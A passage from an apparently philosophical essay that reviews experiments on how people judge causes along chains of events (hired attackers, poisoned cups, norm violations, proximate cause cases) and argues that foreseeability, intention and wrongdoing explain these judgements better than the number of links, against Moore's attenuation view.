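| 2 | 256 | Whether a later event came before the harm | Both men slightly lower with the later event |
| 3 | 136 | Whether each man meant Veronica to die | Ben clearly higher only if Adam didn't mean it |
| 4 | 384 | Both of these | No clear effect of the later event |

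In all four studies, people on average rated the attacker as more of a cause than the person who gave the order. Moore would expect this, since he thinks accomplices usually contribute less than principals. The ratings differ from criminal law in the United States and the United Kingdom, which generally treats someone who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer.

The number of links doesn't seem to be the reason, though. In the first study, Adam's share was about 71 per cent of Ben's. If that gap were the cost of one link, an extra link between the attack and the death should have lowered Ben's rating by a similar proportion. A fall that large would have been hard to miss with 384 participants, but the fourth study found no clear fall at all. In the second study, the later event explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors left over, compared with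 31 per cent for which man people were rating. (This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each participant rated both men but read only one version of the story.)

The later event made the harm seem less foreseeable in both studies. Cheung and colleagues suggest that it had no clear effect on ratings of cause in the fourth study because participants already knew what each man intended, and so had a good idea of what he foresaw. If they are right, distance mattered in the second study because it made the harm seem less foreseeable.

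Intentions could also change the ratings even when the chain of events stayed the same. In the third study, when Adam wanted Ben only to "rough up" Veronica, 76 per cent of participants gave Ben the highest possible rating as a cause and 33 per cent gave it to Adam. When Adam wanted her dead, the two men's ratings did not clearly differ.

The same participants drew diagrams of what caused what. Of the 98 who drew a chain from Adam to Ben to Veronica's death, 32 also drew an arrow straight from Adam to the death, which put him one link away from it. If people counted links, these 32 should have rated Adam higher than the others did, but Cheung and colleagues found no evidence that the diagrams were related to the ratings.

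The but-for test doesn't explain why the attacker ranked higher either. Participants in the fourth study put the chance of the harm happening anyway at 15 per cent without the instigator, who gave the order, and 23 per cent without the attacker. They thought the instigator would probably have found another attacker. Cheung and colleagues think people may give weight to the attacker's physical contact with the victim, and propose testing this with a story in which the attacker poisons a drink instead.

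### The trigger, the hammer and the bullet

In other chains, people rate the earliest cause highest. In *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*, Bauer and Kornmesser (2023) repeated some experiments by Livengood and Sytsma (2020), this time in German. In one story, a son aims a revolver at his father and pulls the trigger. The hammer strikes the cartridge, the gunpowder explodes, and the bullet kills the father. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each of these "caused" the death, on a scale from 1 to 7.

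| Supposed cause | Livengood and Sytsma | Bauer and Kornmesser |
|---|---|---|
| The son | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| The hammer | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The gunpowder | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| The bullet | 4.4 | 5.0 |

If people's ratings simply fell with distance, the son would get the lowest rating. Moore could reply that the son's act began with more causal strength than anything that followed. But if degree of causation means share of the effect, this reply faces the same difficulty as in the case of the organiser who hires a gunman, because the son killed his father only through the hammer, the gunpowder and the bullet.

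Bauer and Kornmesser think that people often take "caused" to mean "was responsible for", and they tested this with a story. A mother who wants to kill her daughter poisons the child's cup and leaves her with a babysitter. The babysitter, who doesn't know about the poison, gives the child juice in the cup, and the child dies. Different groups of participants rated different statements about the story.

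| Statement | Mother | Babysitter |
|---|---|---|
| The person caused the death | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| The named person's action caused the death | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| The action caused the death (no name given) | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| The child would not have died that evening without the action | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The babysitter's average rose from 2.0 to 6.0, although the story stayed the same. This supports Bauer and Kornmesser's view that the low rating reflects her innocence. But participants rated the earlier act higher with every wording. In another version, they gave only a middling rating (4.3) even to the claim that drinking the poison caused the child's death, although drinking it was the last step before she died.

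Bauer and Kornmesser excluded 1,370 people who failed questions about the stories and kept 1,189, so these results describe fairly careful readers. Even so, the average ratings in the original experiments were similar.

Ben and the babysitter are each one step closer to a death than the person who started the chain of events. Yet people rate Ben above Adam, while they rate the babysitter far below the mother, perhaps because Ben knew he was hurting someone. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, describe research by Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2009) that fits this explanation. People looking for an event's cause trace the chain back until they reach someone who acted intentionally, even if very unusual physical events came later. They would therefore stop at Ben but go past the babysitter to the mother.

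### Two links, different judgements

Nagel and Stephan also describe an experiment by Johnson and Ahn (2015) that compared chains of equal length. In one, Allison exercises, becomes thirsty and drinks a bottle of water. In another, Ned eats spicy food, drinks a lot of water and then has to urinate. People rated both links in each chain highly. They agreed that the exercise caused Allison to drink, but gave much lower ratings to the claim that the spicy food caused Ned to urinate.

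A fixed loss at each link can't explain this, because both chains have two links. Multiplying the strengths of the links can't explain it either, since two strong links should make a fairly strong chain in both cases. Johnson and Ahn found that people were more willing to connect the first event with the last if they remembered the whole series as a single unit. Exercising and then drinking water is a more familiar sequence than eating spicy food and then urinating.

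Nagel and Stephan kept the first and last steps of a causal chain the same and changed what came between them. In their first experiment, 139 people saw data on ten pupils in which, for example, girls generally got high marks in gymnastics and boys got low ones. The participants rated how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's gender was "crucial" for the mark. Some then learned that the girls were more agile, and others that the teacher liked girls better. Ratings fell more among those who learned about the teacher, although both groups gave similar probability estimates.

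A second experiment, with 201 people, suggests that the teacher's decision broke the chain for some reason other than being a deliberate human act. In this experiment, a warning light at a funfair ride comes on for heavy passengers, who then have to get off. Learning that a careful operator was switching the light on for safety changed people's ratings of how much the passengers' weight mattered no more than learning that a built-in scale was doing it. The ratings fell further when people learned that the operator disliked heavy people and enjoyed embarrassing them, about as much as when the light turned out to have nothing to do with weight.

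These effects were small, and although the comparisons that Nagel and Stephan had planned were statistically significant, the broader tests were not. The experiments also asked about patterns in a group instead of a single event. Still, the result suggests that an intervening deliberate act makes an earlier cause seem less important mainly when the act is wrong.

Nagel and Stephan suggest that stability may also matter. With a different teacher, gender would probably no longer affect the marks, but agility still would. But people don't always treat a more stable cause as a stronger one. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld and colleagues (2020) asked about candidates who passed an exam. Participants gave an average rating of 76 to studying only the topic that came up, and 64 to spending the same time on both topics. Studying both was the more stable cause, since it would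 have helped whichever topic came up. When the question was about responsibility, stability raised the ratings instead.

### Knowing more about the same mechanism

The best evidence that people respond to the number of links comes from experiments in which they learn more about a connection they already know. *Interpolating causal mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments in which participants saw identical data about a cause and an effect. Those who then learned that the cause worked through an intermediate step judged the effect less probable given the cause than those who learned that it worked directly.

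Stephan and colleagues consider this a mistake. They think people often confuse discovering a step that was there all along with adding a new one. Suppose someone knows that a link has a strength of 0.8, then learns that it consists of two smaller links and assigns each a strength of 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.64 for the whole link, but its strength is still 0.8.

Moore could point out that people did judge the connection to be weaker when they thought of it as having more steps. But this brings back Beebee's problem about counting events. If people think a cause is weaker when they hear about more of the steps, their judgements depend partly on how someone describes the events.

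People also judge actions more leniently when the chain from action to outcome is longer or its links are weaker. Engelmann and Waldmann, in *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, found this in three experiments with 1,302 people in total. Foreseeability was the crucial factor, and distance had only a small effect when the experiments controlled for other influences. Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, explains that people may think a chain connects an action to its outcome less strongly than a direct link would, so they think the agent was less able to foresee the outcome and judge the agent less harshly.

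The length of a chain should then matter much less if the agent was sure every step would follow, as with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame.

### Pens, bookends and an air rifle

Breaking a rule can affect causal judgements even when two people do the same thing. Knobe and Shapiro describe an experiment about a university department that allows administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens from the receptionist's desk. In practice, both groups usually take pens. One morning a professor and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Either person could have prevented the problem by not taking a pen, but participants tended to say that only the professor caused it.

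Knobe and Shapiro use a story with a harmless outcome to argue that participants weren't simply trying to blame the professor. Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband Bill gets the right half from a friend. People rate Sue as less of a cause of the couple having the pair if Bill stole his half than if he bought it. Nobody deserves blame for having matching bookends, so Knobe and Shapiro think people rate Sue lower because Bill did something abnormal.

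The effect of breaking a rule changes when either person's act would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector, which either of them would have set off alone. Their boss has told Suzy to come. Participants rated Billy as less of a cause when the boss had told him to stay away than when he was allowed to be there. If people called Billy a cause in order to blame him, breaking the rule should have raised his rating.

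Knobe and Shapiro use these findings to explain proximate cause. On their account, judges first form a view about whether someone's conduct broke a norm. This affects how much of a cause they think the conduct was, which affects whether they hold the person liable. The Legal Realists were therefore right that moral judgement affects findings of proximate cause, but wrong to think that findings of proximate cause don't affect the decision.

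When a harm needed two acts, the more abnormal one replaces the other as its cause. Knobe and Shapiro cite cases in which a city had left a dangerous excavation open. When someone carelessly forced the victim into it, the court held that the city was a cause of the injury. When someone deliberately pushed the victim in, the court held that the city was not a cause. The deliberate push added no links to the chain, so the number of events can't explain the difference.

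They also describe a longer chain in which the first wrong still led to liability. Just before Christmas 1924, a New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. The shopkeeper refused to let the boy's mother return it, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it and took turns with a friend shooting at a target on a cellar door. One shot went through the door and hit a seven-year-old, who lost the sight in one eye. The court ordered the shopkeeper to pay $23,000. The ruling fits Knobe and Shapiro's account if the illegal sale was more abnormal than anything that followed, which seems plausible.

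Many experiments on norms involve two people acting independently, as the professor and the assistant do, so applying their results to long chains takes some guesswork. Nagel and Stephan's case of the prejudiced operator gives limited support for extending them this way. Researchers also disagree about whether norms are part of the ordinary idea of causation, as in the formal account that ranks causes by normality, or merely bias people's judgements.

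Both views are a problem for Moore. If norms are part of the ordinary idea of causation, people who call something a weak cause aren't talking about the mind-independent relation he means. If norms bias people's judgements, those judgements are less reliable evidence about that relation.

### From judgements to causation

All of these experiments used short chains, usually with two to four links, whereas thousands of events separate Caesar from a business that loses money today. A tiny loss at each link would not show up in chains this short, so the experiments can't rule it out. If causation weakened by a thousandth per link, a cause would keep more than 99 per cent of its strength after four links, but less than 1 per cent after 5,000. But a loss that small would hardly reduce the causal contribution of an accomplice or a speeding streetcar driver, and Moore wants attenuation to explain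 those cases too.

How much the experiments matter also depends on what a theory of causation is for. Bauer and Kornmesser say that Livengood and Sytsma assume such a theory should agree with what people ordinarily call causes. On that assumption, the babysitter's low rating is evidence that she did not cause the death. Bauer and Kornmesser reply that how people use the word "cause" can differ from how they think about causation, because people answer very differently about the same story when the question avoids the word.

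Moore doesn't need to accept either position, because he thinks ordinary judgements about whether causation weakens along a chain can be mistaken.

Moore uses ordinary judgements as evidence, and he thinks the number of events in the chain best explains them. The experiments bear most directly on that explanation. People do sometimes treat distant causes as weaker, but foreseeability, intentions and wrongdoing explain more of the results than the number of events does. If the same is true of judgements about Caesar, Moore needs another reason to think causation itself weakens along a chain.
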